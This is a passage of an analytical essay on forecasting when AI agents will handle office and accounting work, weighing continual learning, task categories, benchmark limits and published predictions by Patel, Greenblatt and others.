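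The two essays agree that trained models generalise poorly from one field to another, and that AI will need data from real work to learn real jobs. Forethought expects companies to collect this data after the explosion. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. AI would learn skills particular to one position by following the person doing the job, like an apprentice.

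This answers part of Reed's argument about missing data. The employee with the hotel bill had no record of how her accounts department worked either. She created the data she needed by filing a report and having it rejected. A human-like learner could do the same as soon as a firm let it work there, so a lack of stored data rules out only systems that have to be competent before they start.

Forethought and Reed disagree about whether researchers can recognise a good learning method by testing it on digital tasks alone. Forethought says they can, because learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used for text and later worked for images, sound and robots. Researchers could develop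 a method on programming and mathematics, then check it on accounting software and government computer systems before trusting it with other work. Reed says researchers couldn't tell which method was better without the real problems to test them on.

Forethought's impressive examples are methods that became famous because they carried over to new tasks. Other methods have failed to carry over, even from one digital task to another. EfficientZero V2 scored many times the human level in one Atari game and zero in another. Self-distillation preserved three skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' study, but in Wang and colleagues' study, a model trained with a different version on a sequence of four skills lost most of its gains. Forethought can answer that researchers would catch such failures by testing methods on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers in these studies did catch them.

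Digital tests tend to give clear results quickly, so they may still all lack the slow, unclear feedback found in some real work. An accounts department, for example, may take weeks to reject a claim and never explain why. A method that did best on every digital test might be poor at learning from such feedback. The complete isolation Reed describes is also unrealistic, since AI companies already have customers, and Forethought expects researchers to have some real tasks for checking their methods.

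Their predictions are also about different levels of skill. Forethought mainly asks how soon AI could do most existing jobs, for which recordings of competent people would help a lot. Reed asks when AI could far surpass people at things like running a large company, where recordings show only what people have already tried and each new attempt may take years. His prediction could therefore be right for that kind of work even if it is wrong for jobs like accounting.

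Researchers could already test whether laboratory results predict which ways of making learning last will work best in real offices. They could rank ten existing methods, including notes, self-distillation and practice in simulation, by how well they worked on programming, games and office software in a laboratory. They could then use each method for three months in several accounts departments and rank the methods again by how many corrections the staff had to repeat. If the two rankings largely agreed, developers could make a lot of progress on learning through tests run in a data centre. If they did not, automated researchers would have to wait for results from real offices, as human researchers do.

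## What the gap implies for forecasts of the next few years

Reed and Forethought disagree about how soon automated researchers could develop a better learner. An employer can partly forecast what agents will be doing in her accounts department by 2029 without resolving that disagreement, because much of the department's work may not need a better learner.

### A forecast for one department

A forecaster can list the tasks a worker does in a month and group the hours spent on them by how an AI agent could become competent at each task. *Common tasks*, such as matching invoices to orders, are much the same in most firms, so a developer can have a model practise them on a copy of the software. *Session tasks* depend on the firm, but an agent can read everything it needs before it starts, such as the expense policy and last year's claims. *Experience tasks* depend on unwritten knowledge that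 a worker picks up over months, such as which supplier always revises its "final" invoices.

She then estimates how likely agents are to do each kind of task to her standard by a given date. The evidence differs for each. Test scores on similar work are useful for common tasks, trials with unfamiliar tools and scattered files for session tasks, and for experience tasks she needs to know whether any product keeps what it learns. Suppose she arrives at these figures:

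| Kind of task | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Session | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| Experience | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The 50% figure is based on a forecast Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2025, which gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily and quickly as a person. The other figures are assumptions.

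To combine them, she multiplies each probability by that kind of task's share of the hours and adds the results. If common tasks take 60% of the hours, session tasks 30% and experience tasks 10%, the expected share that agents can do by the end of 2029 is

0.60 × 85% + 0.30 × 65% + 0.10 × 25% = 73%

If experience tasks instead take 40% of the hours, and the other two shrink proportionally, to 40% and 20%, the answer falls to 57%.

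| Experience tasks' share of hours | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 73% | 88% |
| 40% | 33% | 57% | 75% |

If progress is steady between these dates, the expected share passes half in early 2028 in the top row and about 14 months later in the bottom row. The effect on staffing is larger. Suppose agents do all the common and session tasks but no experience tasks, and people need a quarter as long to check a task as to do it. A department of ten would then need 3.25 people if experience tasks take 10% of the hours, and 5.5 if they take 40%.

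The chance that agents can do the whole job hardly depends on the shares. It is at most 50% by 2032 in either row, because even a few experience tasks would keep a person in the job. If the three estimates were independent, the chance would be 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50, or about 40%. But a better learning method would help with all three kinds of task, so the chance should be between 40% and 50%. Forecasting AGI in Patel's sense therefore requires a date for lasting learning, and forecasting employment requires the shares as well.

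These sums assume that the department can separate the tasks that need local experience from the rest. Suppose instead that every task has five steps, and each step has the same independent chance of needing local experience. An agent could finish 59% of tasks alone (0.9⁵) if that chance is 10%, but only 8% if it is 40%.

Work can also move from one category to another. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel's August 2026 interview with the chief scientist at Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that within an hour a leading model can understand a large codebase about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as one who has spent two years. He guesses that Anthropic's models of 2024 and early 2025 could match a person who had spent perhaps a day on it. If this trend continues, some experience tasks will become session tasks even without progress on updating weights. That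 should happen more slowly in accounts work, where many of the rules are unwritten.

A small firm may have to wait longer than a large one for a model that retains what it learns. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a company can run a model like DeepSeek-V3 efficiently only if it handles more than about 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A large firm could send that many requests to its own updated copy, but a single user with a separate copy might need over 100 times as much computing per request. The problem would be much smaller if a few added weights, as in LoRA, could hold what the model had learned about each firm.

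### Different forecasts from the same gap

Patel has changed his reasons more than his dates. In June 2025 he also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Someone who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027* replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn on the job, for which he gave even odds by the end of 2028. His date is four years earlier than Patel's almost entirely because he expected AI to become better than any human programmer by about then and to speed up the research by automating it.

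In December 2025, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two. He also expected competitors to copy any early success quickly, so that no company would get far ahead. By August 2026 he had changed his mind about competition. He thought that a company whose models learned from use would pull further ahead, because more customers would give it more experience to learn from, and that customers would find it hard to switch.

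Patel also raised his estimate of what companies can achieve without human-like learning. In June 2026, he granted that training models on common tasks had enormous value, citing the companies' revenue as evidence. After the August interview, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could produce several years of progress in one year. This second concession is limited, because it concerns what would happen after AI research is automated, while his December objection was that models with poor learning abilities could not solve the problem of learning. He still thinks AI that relies on notes passed from one session to the next cannot do whole jobs as well as people.

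Other sceptics go much further and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. They argue that someone has a skill only if they can adapt when circumstances change, which models cannot do if they learn thousands of times more slowly than people. DeepMind's program AlphaStar, for example, needed about 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so the program needed at least 2,500 times as much.

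This comparison measures efficiency during training, and AlphaStar's weights did not change when it met a new opponent. But Astra learned ARC Prize's games within a session, also with fixed weights, so slow training does not rule out quick adaptation later. A supporting claim from 2025, that language models had never produced a correct new idea, is also out of date. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. These results make the sceptics' extreme confidence hard to justify, though their point about adapting to change still applies to experience tasks.

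If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a much more efficient learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, steady progress with present models is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A forecaster could instead use the rate of past breakthroughs. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at large scale and scaling up language model pretraining. He estimates roughly one a decade, but would also accept one every 7 years or one every 20.

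chance of at least one in four years = 1 − e^(−4 × rate)

A rate of one breakthrough a decade gives a 33% chance, and the other two rates give 44% and 18%. The chance of finding the algorithm Byrnes has in mind should be lower, since the next breakthrough might be about something else.

Amodei and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expect the present approach to yield lasting learning soon. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Their access to experiments that outsiders cannot see is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work for a company that benefits from optimism.

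Greenblatt's forecast lies between Patel's and Anthropic's. In August 2026 his median dates were about 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research, and about 2033 for AI that could beat people at any job it was put into. He thinks the second would probably follow within a year of the first, but the medians are further apart because either step might take a very long time, and these long delays add up. Adding a typical wait to the median date for the first step will therefore tend to give too early a date for the second.

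He also gives a reason to expect research to be automated before models learn as efficiently as people. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much as a person from the same data and computing would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He concludes that models will either stay less sample-efficient than people for some time or need far more computing for each example.

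Greenblatt doubts that better RL environments will suddenly speed up progress. Companies have been improving their environments for years, so the existing trend already includes the benefit. He thinks that even if a company stopped making mistakes in its training runs and got four times as much from its computing, it would gain only about half a year of progress.

Patel gives more weight to human experts. He pointed out to Greenblatt that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, and asked how AI could improve at running a factory or persuading politicians without similar data. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and that environments have improved mainly because developers know better what to build and have AI do much of the building. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy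 would stop without it. He is right that something can be important despite its small share of spending, but if AI can build most of the environments, a shortage of experts wouldn't necessarily slow progress much on common tasks. Experience tasks are different because neither the experts nor the AI knows the firm's unwritten rules.

### Predictions that can already be checked

Douglas's prediction about continual learning had not come true in public by December 2026. In May, Andrew Lampinen, who studies how people and AI learn, wrote of a growing sense that continual learning was one of the areas where the gap between people and AI was largest (Lampinen, 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*). In August, Patel still placed the time when it "works" in the future, and no large developer had released a working version since. Douglas's word "satisfying" is vague enough for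 him to claim success if Anthropic has an unreleased method, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

Patel made a safer prediction in December 2025, that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they *called* continual learning. The start-up Trajectory's platform roughly fits that description. But the largest companies offered little beyond better memory for past sessions, so if Patel meant them, he was at best half right.

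So far, events have favoured Patel in his disagreement with Anthropic's researchers about computer use. In 2025 Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken expected reliable agents by the end of 2026, and Patel bet against it. By Patel's account of their forecast, a user would be able to say "Go do my taxes" and the agent would search emails and orders, request missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form.

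The closest public evidence comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in August scored ten predictions she had made in January for Planned Obsolescence. She had given AI an 80% chance of organising a children's birthday party for about 20 guests during 2026, and a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100. She judged it unclear whether AI could organise the party, and said the wedding was "very clearly far" from achieved, even though people would pay for it. In mathematics, by contrast, several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Across all her categories, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, though she notes that she chose easily specified tasks, which tend to suit AI.

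Patel's revenue predictions have done worse. In December 2025 he wrote that people would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that matched human workers, and that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off". He put knowledge workers' pay at tens of trillions of dollars a year. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue for 2025 was over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. With Anthropic's revenue, the total was about $30 billion. That is three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion in pay, rather than the four Patel claimed.

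Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Both figures come from unnamed sources and project revenue from one short period over a whole year. If they are about right, the two companies were together taking in about $135 billion a year, and the shortfall had fallen to a factor of about 220. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, alongside significant progress on continual learning. One more doubling would meet the revenue part of that forecast, perhaps years early, without the progress on learning. Customers evidently find models that don't learn on the job more useful than he expected.

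Greenblatt was probably right about RL environments but underestimated the speed of progress. In September 2025 he extrapolated the existing trend and estimated that in about three years AI could complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. By April 2026 he thought public models could already do this for programming tasks that needed no new ideas (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, 2026). He raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He attributed the faster progress mainly to the models' ability to keep testing and correcting their own work, together with better supporting software. This isn't evidence of a sudden improvement in RL environments, but companies publish too little about their training to rule one out.

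### Why scores can rise faster than usefulness

Greenblatt's mistake shows how much a model's measured ability depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers often measure models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. He had expected the horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's standard set, and now puts it at around 20 times. On typical tasks inside AI companies, he thinks it is only a third to half as long as on METR's set. On these estimates, a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about five working weeks on easily checked programming, but only three to five hours on a company's typical work.

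When a task is easy to check, developers can train a model on it, and the model can later test its own work and try again until it passes. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for agents, which then completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work on large programming projects. When he had agents do research, the main obstacle was their poor judgement about what was worth doing. He thinks judgement is improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks.

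An employer also needs more than a 50% success rate. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on moderately hard, easily checked programming tasks, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Someone has to find the failures and redo the work, so the 50% horizon can rise a lot before a firm saves much labour.

Even when an AI agent completes a task, its work may not be usable. METR (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large programming projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use without changes, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Those agents date from early 2025, but in March 2026 METR still found that the real projects would not accept many solutions that passed a popular coding test.

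A test can leave out the part of a job that matters most, as it can with taxes. Experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's on about 71% of GDPval tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, one GDPval task is to file a tax return for an invented person, using documents supplied with the task. Patel's taxes also involve finding the documents and getting invoices from people who have not sent them. A model could therefore do the GDPval task perfectly and still leave Patel with much of the work on his taxes.

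Dwarkesh Patel adds that much of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people. A model that matches the median worker may therefore add less value than the comparison suggests. If so, models could also suddenly become more useful once they match the best people.

### Missing abilities or slow adoption

Patel argues that AI is not yet useful enough, and he calls it "cope" to blame firms for being slow to adopt it. Companies hire people all the time, he reasons, and human-like AI would be easier to take on. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could hire copies of an agent it already knew to be good. He quotes Byrnes, who points out that skilled, experienced immigrants can join an economy immediately.

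The comparison with immigrants is good, but firms already have contracts, managers and references for people, and they know who is responsible when an employee pays the wrong supplier. They would have to work out much of this for agents, even very capable ones. That might delay adoption by months or years, but it would hardly stop firms from using agents if they cost far less than people.

Patel's own business is a useful test because he is keen on AI and has no bureaucracy to get in the way. By June 2025 he had spent over 100 hours building tools for his podcast, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple text tasks and still hired people. This suggests that the models lacked abilities he needed. But if Greenblatt was right that simple fine-tuning would have solved those particular problems, the abilities were achievable and no one had yet built them into a product.

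Other evidence also suggests that people use only part of what the models can do. Greenblatt expected fairly simple improvements in supporting software to make models significantly more useful than the versions in common use in early 2026. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC Prize's public games by changing two settings. Zvi Mowshowitz says that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, "it's done". Every firm has to spend time working some of this out.

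The revenue figures are evidence for the opposite view. If the reports are accurate, the two companies' combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold in less than a year, so customers can adopt AI quickly when it does something they want. New models also came out during that time, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from better abilities and how much from customers making more use of abilities that models already had. A researcher could separate the two by following firms that kept using the same model for two years. If the firms kept giving it more work throughout, adoption had been slow. If their use levelled off within a few months and jumped when they changed to a better model, the old model's ability had been the limit.

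For whole jobs, Patel's explanation fits better. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase projects, and customers' hesitation to adopt AI can't explain that result. For individual tasks he overstates his case, because better software and setup can make the same model considerably more useful. The employer's estimates for common tasks should therefore allow time for adoption, while for experience tasks the missing ability matters more.

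### What should change a forecast

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one view than another. Suppose the employer gives a 20% chance that agents will learn her department's unwritten rules by the end of 2029. She thinks that if they will, there is a 60% chance that a product will pass an independent test of lasting learning by the end of 2027, and if they won't, a 10% chance. If a product passes, her estimate should rise to

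(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If none passes, it should fall to 10%. One success would change her forecast much more than another year without one.

| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| After a month in an unfamiliar firm, an agent makes fewer mistakes than a fresh copy, even without its notes | Much shorter for experience tasks, if the agent has also kept its older skills |
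| A developer needs tens of examples instead of thousands to teach a model one firm's rule | Shorter, because a single department could supply enough |
| AI companies offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work | Somewhat shorter, since it suggests that the companies can use the experience |
| An agent matches a top player after 50 hours with a complicated new game, without guides or special training | Shorter for session tasks |
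| An agent organises a large wedding from start to finish | Shorter for session tasks, especially those that involve dealing with people |
| Test scores rise, but project managers accept no more of the agents' work | Longer for all three kinds of task |
| Agents do no better when they get all the relevant facts on one page | Longer for common and session tasks, because the agents lack more than local knowledge |
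| Longer notes stop helping, or agents keep applying old notes where they don't belong | Longer for work that relies on memory outside the weights |

Some of these signs are already mixed. *When Memories Get Good* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that better use of memory will make a modest form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Such progress should raise the employer's estimate for session tasks more than for experience tasks.

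Other events should barely change a forecast. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He also expects that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. If both happen, someone who shares his view should hardly change her dates, but someone who had relied on Anthropic's prediction should move hers later.
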